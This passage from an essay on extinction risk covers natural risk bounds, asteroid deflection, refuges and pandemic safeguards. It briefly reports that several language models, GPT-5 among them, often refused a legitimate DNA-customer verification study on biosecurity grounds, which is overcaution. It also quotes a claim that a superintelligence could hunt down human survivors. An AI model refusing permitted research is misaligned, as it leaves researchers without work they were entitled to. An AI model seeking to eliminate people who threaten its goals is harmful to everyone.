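This record might be misleading, because nobody would be here to study it if our ancestors had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that correcting for this less than doubles the bounds in their simplest model. The record would lose its value only if a species needed an almost fixed time, close to 200,000 years, to develop science, which they consider implausible. The bounds also fit the history of other human species, such as *Homo erectus*, which lasted over 1.7 million years.

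The bounds on natural extinction risk do not limit the risks that people create. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If such a war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, several times the highest of the natural bounds.

The natural extinction rate has some appeal as a target, though Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not propose it as one. Under this target, human inventions should add no more danger than nature does, and nobody would have to put a value on the future to apply it. But a risk isn't acceptable just because it is natural. The bounds on the natural rate are also upper limits, and the true rate could be far below them.

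Under cost-benefit analysis, a government keeps buying safeguards until the next one costs more than it is worth, so there is no fixed level of risk it must reach. Suppose that each halving of the 1.85% risk of global catastrophe per decade costs the United States $400 billion. On the pessimistic figures in the second view, the first halving is worth about $6 trillion, the fourth about $750 billion and the fifth about $370 billion. The government should therefore stop after four, with the risk at about 1 in 8,600 per year. With the higher value of a statistical life and the lower discount rate, it should stop after six, at about 1 in 35,000. Counting future people would justify reducing the risk further.

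A zero-tolerance standard is stricter than either. Kent used a comparison with British rules on nuclear waste to call for a risk below about 10^−15 per year. Newberry's estimate of the risk from natural asteroids alone is more than 60,000 times higher. No set of safeguards could bring humanity's total risk below Kent's limit, so the standard can apply only to new activities that people are free to refuse.

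| Standard | Risk per year | Chance of avoiding the event for 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit example (global catastrophe) | 1 in 8,600 | 31% |
| Natural extinction, almost certain bound | 1 in 14,000 | 49% |
| Natural extinction, likely bound | 1 in 87,000 | 89% |
| Natural extinction, bound from the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 99% |
| Kent's comparison with nuclear waste | 1 in 10^15 | Almost 100% |

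Nobody could check from experience whether a set of safeguards had met any of these targets, since even the loosest gives a 99% chance of a century without extinction. A target is still useful for showing how much work remains. Reducing the risk from 0.13% to 1 in 870,000 takes about ten halvings, or three to four at each of the three stages. Where resilience can do little, as with AI, prevention and response would have to provide about five each. A bundle that removes a few per cent of the risk achieves only a small part of that reduction, even if it easily pays for itself.

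### Why threats cannot be judged one at a time

Comparing the cost and benefit of averting each catastrophe separately, and averting every one that passes, can lead to the wrong decision, as Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes*. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve people's future consumption unless averted. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Wellbeing in each period is −1/C, where C is consumption, so losses reduce wellbeing more when people are poorer.

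| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People would give up 40% of their consumption to avert either catastrophe, so averting either one alone is worth its cost of 35%. But they would give up only 60% to avert both, not 80%. Once they have paid to avert one, averting the other is worth 33% of their remaining consumption but still costs 35% of it, so they do best by averting only one.

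Dealing with the worst catastrophe first can also be a mistake. In another example, averting the first of three catastrophes is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it. Averting each of the others is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. If people could avert only one, they should choose the first. If they could avert any number, their best plan is to avert only the other two.

Martin and Pindyck also worked through an example with rough figures for seven real dangers. With moderate risk aversion, society should avert all but climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With higher risk aversion, it should avert climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The inputs are speculative, so the example is better evidence that the choices depend on each other than that any particular choice is right.

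These effects matter most when protection takes a large share of income. If averting each catastrophe in the first example cost 5% instead of 35%, averting both would clearly be best. Shulman and Thornley's bundle would cost about 0.14% of American GDP per year, so paying for one part would hardly affect the case for the others. A halt to AI might cost far more in lost growth, and a government would have to judge it alongside whatever else it was paying for.

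The catastrophes in this model make people poorer but always leave survivors. A second danger of this kind makes averting the first more valuable, so people would give up only 33% of consumption to avert one catastrophe if it were the only one. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019), the same effect helps explain why people should be willing to give up more than 10% of consumption to avert deadly pandemics. But a second danger of extinction makes averting the first less valuable, as in Thorstad's point about background risk.

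On the illustrative figures above, humanity would last about 770 years on average. Removing engineered pandemics alone would add about 230 years, and removing AI risk alone would add about 2,560. Removing both would raise the average to 100 million years if asteroids were the only remaining danger. People who value the distant future therefore have a strong reason to deal with all the large threats together. For people who care only about the next decade, the benefit of removing both threats very nearly equals the sum of the benefits of removing each one, because both are unlikely to strike in so short a time.

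### Refuges and the last survivors

If prevention and response both fail, some people might still survive in a refuge. There is no agreed minimum number of survivors needed to avoid extinction. The 2022 forecasting tournament used a threshold of 5,000 to define extinction for its questions, and the 7,000 in the argument about engineered pandemics was an assumption. Even 5,000 survivors would probably die out if they were scattered in families that never met, because they could not intermarry or share skills as people in one valley could.

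Safeguards must also help survivors recover. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe survivors who never regain modern technology and later die in another disaster that an advanced civilisation could have avoided. A refuge therefore needs tools, seeds and knowledge as well as people. Several refuges are safer than one. If each had a one in ten chance of lasting, and their failures were independent, twenty would give an 88% chance that at least one lasted.

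The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges that are permanently occupied. Permanent occupation matters most against a disease that spreads before it causes symptoms, because people who entered after the alarm might bring it with them. For an asteroid impact or nuclear winter, a refuge needs enough food to last until the darkness ends. The researcher Nick Beckstead has argued that new refuges would add little, since submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already provide some of this protection.

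Refuges would not protect people from every threat. A gamma-ray burst or a poison throughout the atmosphere could reach people wherever they were, and a hostile group could search for the shelters. *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that bunkers could already save enough people from most catastrophes to preserve the species, but that a superintelligent machine could find and "neutralize" any survivors who threatened its goals.

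On the illustrative figures, refuges that halved the risk from pandemics and asteroids but did nothing about AI would lower the total extinction risk by only 12%. If other safeguards had already removed the AI risk, the same refuges would halve the remaining risk.

Whole countries could serve as refuges too. *No Place to Hide?* reviews research on nuclear war, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and several threats to electricity and computer networks, and finds no place on Earth that could withstand all of them. Australia does best overall, but even Australia would need trade and help from other countries. Protective features can also conflict with each other. Isolation, for instance, keeps out disease but makes it harder to import what the country lacks.

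### Safeguards against one threat or against many

Safeguards range from specific to general. Asteroid deflection addresses one threat, while restricting access to dangerous information could hinder many kinds of attacker. Preventing regional wars would make it easier for countries to cooperate against every direct cause of extinction, though it would not remove any of those causes itself. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not settle which kind of safeguard would do the most good per additional dollar.

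Safeguards that really are general have a large advantage. On the illustrative figures, cutting the risk from every threat by a tenth would lower the total yearly risk by 0.013 percentage points, as much as removing 43% of the risk from engineered pandemics. General safeguards are also more likely to help if the estimates are wrong or an unforeseen danger appears. But a safeguard that looks general can easily miss the largest threat, as the refuges show.

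Beckstead gives another reason not to focus only on events that would kill everyone. Apart from AI, every threat he considers is much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to cause extinction directly, and civilisation might never fully recover from such a disaster. If a disaster of that size were 100 times as likely as direct extinction and had a 1% chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects, the two would contribute equally to the risk of existential catastrophe. Beckstead guesses that their contributions are roughly similar, though no modern civilisation has had to recover from such a loss.

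ÓhÉigeartaigh makes a related argument that doesn't depend on permanent collapse. A civilisation that avoids or handles nuclear wars, pandemics and environmental damage will have more resources, better foresight and more practice at cooperation when it meets a threat that could kill everyone. This is a good reason to include safeguards against lesser disasters. But a government that expects dangerous AI or engineered pathogens within ten years will also need safeguards specific to those threats, because these benefits build slowly and may not come in time.

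## Asteroid redirection: prepare now or wait

Asteroid defence may add more risk than it removes, because a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. This is usually called the deflection dilemma. The American aerospace writer Dandridge Cole raised it in the early 1960s, and Sagan and Ostro used it to argue for delay in 1994.

The natural danger depends on the object's size. The first three intervals below come from Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, and the last is the rate used in Newberry's estimates.

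| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Possible damage | Share that astronomers have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 m | A few decades | Over 1,000 injuries, as at Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 | A small fraction |
| 140 m | 30,000 years | Devastation of a region | About 30% of those between 140 m and 1 km, as of 2023 |
| 1 km | 500,000 years | Close to the threshold for a global catastrophe | Over 95% |
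| 10 km | 150 million years | Possible human extinction | Very probably all |

The last column covers only asteroids. Comets from the outer solar system can arrive without warning, and they are the strongest reason to prepare now.

### Sagan and Ostro's case for waiting

Sagan and Ostro argued in four steps:

1. An impact that would disrupt civilisation happens once every few hundred thousand years on average, so the odds are one in a few thousand per century.
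2. Any technology that can deflect such an object away from Earth could also direct a harmless one at Earth.
3. Nobody knows how likely misuse is, but it is probably much likelier than a natural impact.
4. Governments should therefore survey the sky now, and develop deflection only if astronomers find an object on a collision course.

To compare the natural risk with more familiar dangers, they converted it into deaths per year. They divided their guess of 1.5 billion deaths by an interval of 500,000 years:

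1.5 billion deaths ÷ 500,000 years = 3,000 deaths per year.

Smoking was killing about 3 million people a year at the time, a thousand times as many. The figure for impacts is an average over a very long period in which almost every year has no deaths. It has also fallen since 1994, because astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids and none of them is due to hit Earth in the next hundred years. Ord's 1 in 120,000 chance of an impact by an asteroid wider than a kilometre this century would give about 125 deaths a year, again assuming an impact would kill 1.5 billion people.

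Sagan and Ostro accepted that one could consider extinction, however improbable, a different kind of disaster from smoking. But they thought anyone who argues this way must also consider every other improbable disaster of that kind, such as an airborne form of HIV or the release of biological weapons. They doubted that anyone had shown asteroids to be the worst of these dangers.

The conclusion depends mostly on the third step, which they supported with history instead of a calculation. Early in 1945, Hitler ordered the destruction of things the German people would need to survive, so neither retaliation nor harm to their own country deters every ruler. The claim also doesn't require misuse to be likely. If the natural risk is 1 in 5,000 per century, misuse is the greater danger once its probability exceeds 0.02% per century.

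They thought that with decades of warning, little would be lost by waiting, and later technology might be both safer and less expensive. They favoured a proposed survey called Spaceguard, whose planners expected to find over 95% of kilometre-sized objects within thirty years for $300 million. Astronomers have since found that share, so governments have followed the advice to survey first, at least for objects of this size.

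### Why an asteroid makes a poor weapon

Founders Pledge replied in 2024 that Sagan and Ostro had overstated the chance of misuse, at least for the near future. Its first reason is that an attacker has to hit one small target, while a defender only has to make the asteroid miss Earth. A system designed for defence therefore may not be accurate enough for an attack. Sagan and Ostro had agreed that an attack would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude. Founders Pledge does not estimate the difference.

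An asteroid weapon would also be slow. In a 2002 study of space weapons, researchers at the RAND Corporation concluded that an attack would take at least months from the decision to launch it. By then the quarrel that provoked it might be over. Other countries could watch the object approach and, if they had deflection technology, push it off course again.

Finally, anyone able to move a large asteroid could obtain a cheaper weapon of mass destruction. A state with nuclear weapons has little use for a weapon that would also devastate its own territory, and a cult that wanted to kill everyone would find a contagious pathogen much easier to get. Founders Pledge admits that a weapon's lack of military usefulness doesn't guarantee that states won't pursue it, since the Soviet Union spent heavily on biological weapons of doubtful military value.

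These are good reasons to think misuse is unlikely, but two of them depend on other safeguards. Defenders can deflect an asteroid again only if they have a system ready or enough time to build one. If every government followed Sagan and Ostro's advice and one cheated, the others might have neither, so this part of the rebuttal is also an argument against waiting.

The other assumption is that somebody would notice if an asteroid's orbit changed. In Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?*, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf points out that surveys focus on finding new objects and do not recheck whether known ones have changed course. Even a large, catalogued asteroid might move without anyone noticing for some time.

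The rebuttal also applies less to accidents. Companies may one day move asteroids to make them cheaper to mine, and Scharf warns in Nautilus that something will probably go wrong if they do this on a large scale for centuries. An attempt to defend Earth could also push an asteroid too weakly, so that it still hits Earth but in a country that was not in danger before. Founders Pledge adds that a doomsday cult might hack and disable a real deflection mission. That could happen only in the rare case when a large object was already on its way, so Founders Pledge would address the mission's security when somebody planned one.

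### How space settlement could change the odds

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that the danger of an asteroid attack on Earth would grow if people settled other parts of the solar system. An attacker living on Earth would suffer from the darkness and cold that followed a large impact, but settlers on Mars would not. They might also have very different values from people on Earth, and their economy would depend on moving asteroids routinely.

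Their position would also give them a military advantage. Mars is closer than Earth to the main asteroid belt, and its much weaker gravity makes it easier to send heavy objects into space. Deudney thinks a Martian colony could become militarily superior long before its population approached Earth's. If one side were much more vulnerable, the threat of retaliation might no longer prevent war.

Founders Pledge accepts that settlement could raise the risk but still expects it to stay low. Earth would have better defences by then, and steering an asteroid away from Earth would still be easier than steering one into it. A civilisation with enough energy to redirect asteroids could also build faster and more precise weapons, such as powerful lasers. Martians might not regard all of Earth as one enemy either, since Earth's political divisions could extend to Mars.

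For people who regard space settlement as protection against extinction, Deudney's argument is a reason to agree on rules for moving asteroids before anybody settles Mars. It has little bearing on whether to build a defence in the next few decades, when no Mars colony will be able to attack.

### Comets and the case for a standing defence

Sagan and Ostro's plan fails if the warning is short. Long-period comets take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun, and many take millions, so astronomers have never seen most of them. They are dark until the Sun's heat releases gas and dust from their surfaces. In 2020, a space telescope detected the comet NEOWISE only about four months before people could see it with the naked eye. NEOWISE was no danger to Earth, but astronomers could have equally little warning of a comet on a collision course.

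*The Worst Case* (Marks, 2022) argues for a standing defence because a large object could reach Earth before a mission to intercept it was ready. With feasible telescopes, astronomers would not see a ten-kilometre object until it was about as close to the Sun as Jupiter is. It could then reach Earth in less than a year, and designing, building and testing a mission to intercept it would take far longer. NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), the only deflection test so far, spent about ten months just flying to its target.

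In September 2022, the small DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. The collision shortened its orbit, which had taken nearly 12 hours, by 32 minutes. In November 2026, the European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft sent back the first detailed pictures of the damage. Greenwood (2026), in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, reports that the impact flattened one face into a crater as wide as the asteroid and left Dimorphos tumbling. Hundreds of boulders now orbit the pair. Scientists had disagreed about whether DART would leave a crater, change the asteroid's shape or do neither, so they cannot yet predict such collisions reliably. In January 2027, Hera is due to release two small satellites, one of them to help study the asteroid's interior.

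The push needed depends on the warning. According to Byers and Boley, moving the point where an asteroid passes Earth by one Earth radius takes a change in speed of roughly

3.5 centimetres per second ÷ years of warning.

With 35 years of warning, a change of one millimetre per second is enough, which is about what they estimate for DART. With six months, the change must be 70 times larger, and a ten-kilometre object has about 200,000 times the mass of Dimorphos. Stopping it would take millions of spacecraft like DART. (The formula suits warnings of several years and probably understates the problem for shorter ones.)

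Marks therefore wants nuclear devices ready to launch or already in space. NASA judged in a 2007 report that nuclear explosions near an asteroid's surface would be 10 to 100 times more effective than the alternatives it examined. Marks also cites the physicists Philip Lubin and Alexander Cohen, who calculated that existing technology could stop a ten-kilometre object at short notice if governments prepared in advance.

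The usual replies are that such an impact is very unlikely soon, and that a safer technology may turn up in the meantime. Marks doubts this, because anything powerful enough to stop a large comet could also do great harm, so a later generation would face the same dilemma. Even a technology that is harmless in itself could start a war. If an American mission deflected an asteroid heading for the United States, the predicted point of impact might pass across Moscow before moving off the Earth, and Russia might attack to prevent that.

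Marks is less convincing about probability. He points out that a low average rate does not rule out an impact next year, and concludes that governments should take reasonable precautions as soon as possible. But a low rate makes an impact next year very unlikely, and postponing a defence by twenty years adds only the risk of an impact during those years. Marks also argues that finding asteroids does not reduce the chance that one will hit. Finding an asteroid does not change its path, but finding it early can give people time to prevent the impact.

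The risk that an asteroid defence would itself add is a bigger obstacle than its cost. Matheny's estimate of $2.50 per life-year makes a defence look cheap if one counts future generations, and Marks thinks even a trillion dollars would be affordable.

### Comparing the risk removed with the risk added

Four quantities determine whether a ready defence would make people safer over the next century:

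- n, the probability of a natural impact of a given severity
- w, the share of that risk that would come with too little warning to build a defence
- s, the chance that a ready defence would work
- m, the probability of an equally severe impact through misuse or accident that keeping the defence ready would add

If the warning is long, a defence built after the discovery should work about as well as one built today. The natural risk removed by building early is therefore only the short-warning part, and building early reduces the total risk only if

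n × w × s > m.

Estimates of comet risk differ widely. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might account for as much as a quarter of the serious danger, or 1 in 20,000 per century if the total is 1 in 5,000. A team led by the NASA scientist Joseph Nuth, whom Marks quotes, thinks asteroid impacts are about 100 times as common as comet impacts, which would make the comet risk about 1 in 500,000 per century. The team also says comets can carry over 100 times as much energy, which makes the two dangers nearly equal in destructive power. On that basis, half of Matheny's one-in-a-million chance of extinction would come from comets. If comets instead add as much risk as Newberry found for asteroids, the figure is 1 in 150 million.

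The table counts all comet risk as short-warning risk. It also uses a 50% chance that a ready defence would work, which may be too high for a system that nobody has built.

| Disaster and source of the estimate | Short-warning risk per century, n × w | Misuse risk at which a ready defence stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation disrupted, Sagan and Ostro's share for comets | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
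| Civilisation disrupted, Nuth's ratio | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Extinction, half of Matheny's figure | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 4 million |
| Extinction, comets equal to Newberry's figure for asteroids | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 300 million |

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance this century that somebody who controls the defence will try to cause an impact, and a 1 in 100 chance that nobody stops them, then m is 1 in 100,000. With the first row's figures, the defence removes 2.5 times as much risk as it adds, but with the second row's, it adds ten times as much as it removes.

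Causing extinction would be much harder, because it would probably take a ten-kilometre object. If the extra mass makes success a thousand times less likely, m falls to 1 in 100 million. In the third row, the defence then removes 25 times as much risk as it adds, but in the fourth it adds three times as much as it removes.

These figures for misuse are invented, and no one has the evidence to produce good ones. Sagan and Ostro would put m far higher, and Founders Pledge would probably put it lower. It could even be negative. Countries already have nuclear weapons and heavy rockets, so somebody might develop the means to redirect an asteroid even without an official defence. A ready defence could then stop both a comet and an asteroid redirected as a weapon.

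Putting off a decision for twenty years gives up little risk reduction in any row of the table, about 1 in 200,000 in the first and 1 in 1.5 billion in the last. Governments can use that time to lower m, which would make a later defence safer to build.

### Finding objects and watching them

Searching the sky for asteroids is the least controversial safeguard. Richard Moissl of the European Space Agency, quoted in *The weird, high-stakes plan to save Earth from a world-ending asteroid* (Torbet, 2026), says that people can act only on threats they know about. With enough warning, even a fairly small push can deflect a large asteroid. A fuller catalogue would also give an attacker more objects to choose from, but this risk is small compared with the benefit of decades of warning.

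In 1994, astronomers knew of about 200 asteroids that crossed Earth's orbit. By September 2026, they had catalogued 40,000 near-Earth asteroids (Todd 2026, *Scientists have found 40,000 asteroids that could hit Earth*). The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has begun a survey that should find millions of asteroids throughout the solar system (Supercluster, *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World*). Byers and Boley expect the observatory to be able to detect about 60% of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres.

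Ground-based telescopes have trouble seeing objects that approach from the direction of the Sun. NASA's NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, should help detect these objects and very dark asteroids. Byers and Boley expected it in about 2025, but NASA (2026) was still preparing its sunshade in October. China is also planning a warning network that would include spacecraft to watch the same blind spot (Jones, 2026, *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*).

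Most of this work will protect cities and regions. It can do little more to prevent extinction by asteroid, since astronomers very probably know of all the largest ones already. Sagan and Ostro suggested that detectors far from the Sun might eventually give ample warning of comets. These would reduce w without adding any nuclear devices, but nobody has built one.

Watching known asteroids would do more against misuse. If countries regularly measured the orbits of the largest ones and published the results, an unexplained change would be hard to hide. More than one country should take the measurements, because Sagan and Ostro doubted that every country would share its data. This monitoring would address Scharf's criticism and make Founders Pledge's assumption about visibility more realistic. Governments could begin with the asteroids wider than a kilometre, which number far fewer than 40,000.

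### Notice of missions and international control

Countries could also agree to announce any mission that might change an asteroid's orbit and to share its planned path. Founders Pledge lists this among several possible rules, along with reporting accidents and keeping mining companies from moving asteroids too close to Earth. If everyone else gave notice, an attacker's unannounced mission would look suspicious, and other countries would know which orbits to check. Outside experts could also check the shared plans for honest mistakes before launch.

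Founders Pledge does not think such rules are the best use of philanthropic money. It would rather train arms-control experts and improve the security of dangerous technologies in general, because nobody can predict which new weapon will matter most. That is reasonable advice for a donor choosing among many causes, but space agencies already run these missions and could adopt the rules at much lower cost.

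A real asteroid has already tested the procedure for sharing warnings. On 27 January 2025, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1%. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations space office its first formal warning, as Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) recounts. The asteroid is about 61 metres wide, similar in size to the one that flattened over 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest in 1908. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that James Webb Space Telescope observations in February 2026 ruled out any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least a hundred years.

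Nobody had to decide whether to deflect the asteroid 2024 YR4, but countries still have not agreed who would make such a decision. Byers and Boley ask whether the UN Security Council would decide, and what would happen if a permanent member vetoed action. A country might then act alone and claim that necessity excused any breach of international law. Using a nuclear device would raise a further legal problem. Sagan and Ostro noted that treaties of 1963 and 1967 forbid nuclear weapons in space, though they expected governments to relax these rules if civilisation was at stake.

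Deudney proposes that a consortium of spacefaring states control deflection jointly. This would make misuse harder, since no member could launch a mission alone. But if every member has to consent, any one of them can block a defence that all the others need. One compromise would be to require the consent of most members, including at least two rival powers, and to settle which countries would bear the risk if a deflection only partly worked. Members would have to agree on this before a comet appeared, because with only a few months' warning they could easily spend all that time negotiating.

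Sagan and Ostro thought in 1994 that limiting the technology to the United Nations was "wildly unrealistic", and rivalry between nuclear powers still makes joint control difficult. Until countries agree on it, they can test small deflection missions and plan a response to a comet without keeping nuclear devices ready to launch. This would shorten the time needed to build a defence, though probably not enough to stop a comet that was only months away.

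## Engineered pandemics: what protection would be enough

A pandemic could destroy civilisation without infecting everyone. Most people can avoid even a very contagious disease by staying at home, but only while others supply them with food, water and power. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, therefore judge protection by whether the workers who provide these supplies, and the police, can keep working. If too many of them die or refuse to go to work, people run out of supplies and leave home to find more. That spreads the disease, and many people who don't die of it starve. Losing industrial fertiliser alone could starve 3 billion people.

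Preventing collapse is harder than preventing extinction, because a few isolated communities could keep the species going. But a functioning society can keep looking for a cure, which scattered survivors could not do.

### Keeping vital workers safe

Gopal and colleagues would hand out protective equipment in this order:

1. people who supply food, water, power and law enforcement, and those who make more of the equipment
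2. people who repair machinery and make spare parts
3. health and social care workers

Health workers come last because most people would survive a period without hospitals, but nobody survives long without water. People who work alone need no special equipment, so automation and careful scheduling reduce how much a country has to buy. The country also needs an up-to-date list of its vital workers, and it needs its own factories because most international trade would probably stop.

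Ordinary masks would not be good enough. N95 masks block 79% to 90% of coronavirus particles when worn correctly, and 57% to 86% when worn loosely. Suppose that an unprotected worker has a 10% chance of infection each day, and that the risk falls in proportion to the particles blocked. A mask that blocks 90% lowers the daily risk to 1%, but 63% of workers would still catch the disease within 100 days. Gopal and colleagues want respirators that remove 99.97% of infectious particles, which would reduce that share to 0.3%.

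Workers also have to trust the equipment. SARS killed about 10% of its patients in 2002–03, and some families threatened to disown nurses who went to work. Most nurses went anyway, but nobody knows how many would go if the disease were several times deadlier.

Existing respirators that pump filtered air over the face give enough protection, but they are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable. At the target price of about $200 each, equipping 10 million workers would cost $2 billion. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) concludes that the world's stockpiles and factories probably could not supply enough equipment for vital workers. As a fallback, it recommends redistributing existing equipment, changing shifts, housing workers on site and planning how to meet basic needs if infrastructure fails.

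### How much transmission must stop

Protecting vital workers keeps society running during an outbreak. To end the outbreak, the whole population has to block enough transmission. Let R be the number of people each case infects when nobody takes precautions. If precautions block a share b of transmission, each case infects R(1 − b) others. The outbreak shrinks only if this number is below 1, so

b > 1 − 1/R.

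If R is 3, close to the figure for the original COVID virus, people must block more than 1 − 1/3, or 67%, of transmission. If R is 15, as it is for measles, they must block more than 1 − 1/15, or 93%.

The effects of precautions multiply, because each precaution acts on the transmission that the others let through. If masks block 80% of transmission and cleaner air blocks 70% of the rest, 6% remains.

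| R without precautions | Share to block | R with masks alone | R with masks and cleaner air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5.5 (Omicron, a high estimate) | 82% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 93% | 3 | 0.9 |

China's experience in late 2022 shows how hard this can be. Gopal and colleagues cite a model in which each Omicron case infected about 1.6 people under the government's strict controls and 3.1 after it lifted them. The controls had cut transmission by about half, but the country needed a 68% cut to stop the outbreak from growing.

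Protection too weak to stop an outbreak still slows it, which leaves more time to respond. If each case infects three others (R = 3), one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. Blocking 60% of transmission lowers R to 1.2, and the tenth round then has about six new cases.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely buy custom-made DNA, and suppliers can refuse dangerous orders. Suppliers compare each order with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Screening can prevent an attack, but not natural outbreaks or leaks from laboratories that already hold a pathogen.

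Screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids is cheap. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites costs of about £0.10 per order for checking the sequence and £0.95 for checking the customer. If the sequence check flags an order, checking the customer costs about £73.

They also tested whether AI could do some of this work. Five language models and two human experts checked the affiliations, email addresses and sanctions status of 41 researchers with simulated orders. The best model correctly decided whether to flag a concern 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the experts. It cost $1.18 per customer instead of $14.04, including the time a person spent making the final decision about the order. They had to leave out several other models, including GPT-5, because those models often refused the task on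 biosecurity grounds.

The United States tightened its DNA screening rules on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone with federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of the genetic code. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse jobs that an approved screening system has not authorised. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but does not cover private buyers. About 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Two bills in Congress could close this gap.

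Screening rules outside the United States are weaker or unfinished. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that British guidance is voluntary, the European Union expects to adopt a mandatory scheme in 2027, New Zealand's bill has stalled, and China has no national policy, though some large Chinese suppliers screen orders anyway. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to follow it to sell to American customers.

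*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to suppliers that screen, a supplier picked at random would catch a dangerous order about 72% of the time. Someone turned away by one supplier may try another, so it matters that the American policy also requires suspicious orders to be reported to the authorities.

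AI is making screening against lists of known sequences less reliable, because it can help people design sequences that the screening does not recognise. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one response, a Google DeepMind prototype that adds a hidden watermark to AI-designed proteins. The watermark helps only if the designer uses a tool that adds it.

### Looking for new diseases in sewage

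People take precautions only when they know about a threat, and symptoms would reveal a stealth infection too late.

Monitoring sewage can give an earlier warning. Barron says in *Scaling wastewater surveillance for global biosecurity* that dozens of countries already do this, but standard tests find only the pathogens they are designed for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample. Any disease that spreads around the world must first grow rapidly, so Gopal and colleagues propose a network that checks waste from aircraft and travel hubs and flags any sequence that keeps becoming more common, even if nobody recognises it. If the network found a stealth infection when 1% of people had it, about 80 million people would be in danger, but the other roughly 8 billion could still avoid infection.

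Any one virus makes up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, so a sensitive network needs a lot of sequencing. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2021 estimate that a network for the United States would cost $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run, or about $122 billion over a decade. Sequencing is much cheaper now. Laboratories can also cut the cost by concentrating the genetic material of known viruses, but they may then miss an unfamiliar one.

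The programmes that exist in 2026 are far smaller:

- The British government is spending £3 million to expand a programme that tests each sample for many pathogens, according to UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026).
- Swiss scientists already track flu, COVID and RSV in sewage and want to look for unknown threats next, as Euronews' *How sifting through sewage could help scientists spot the next pandemic* (2026) reports.
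- The American company Biobot tried metagenomic sequencing during the 2026 football World Cup, as two of its staff recount in *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (2026).

Cooke, in *Preparing for the unknown*, likewise says that the technology exists but that health systems have used it only on a small scale.

A warning also has to persuade people. Gopal and colleagues doubt that elected leaders would order costly restrictions when nobody was in hospital and the harm might come after they left office. They suggest recruiting respected doctors and scientists now, so that they could assess a threat within days. If armed forces then told their own personnel to take extreme precautions, the public would probably notice.

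### Cleaning indoor air

Ventilation and ultraviolet light can reduce transmission even if nobody changes their behaviour, so they also protect people who refuse masks or deny that there is a pandemic. In the 1940s, ultraviolet lamps high on classroom walls helped suppress tuberculosis and possibly chickenpox. They were much less effective when the children travelled on buses without lamps.

Newer lamps emit far-UVC, a shorter wavelength of ultraviolet light thought to be much safer for skin and eyes. Gopal and colleagues report that levels already permitted in North American workplaces can inactivate 90% of airborne viruses within a minute. The lamps are less effective against droplets that pass directly between people close together, and they don't protect people in homes or vehicles without them. Researchers also need to establish how bright the lamps can safely be.

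Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that ordinary infections cost American employers $300 billion a year in lost productivity. Lamps that prevented a tenth of those losses would save $30 billion a year even without a pandemic, though the paper gives no price for installing them everywhere. Few buildings have them now, and an EA Forum post, *Protecting against vital worker shortages in extreme pandemics*, describes germicidal light as "close to nonexistent in the workplace".

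### Making vaccines faster

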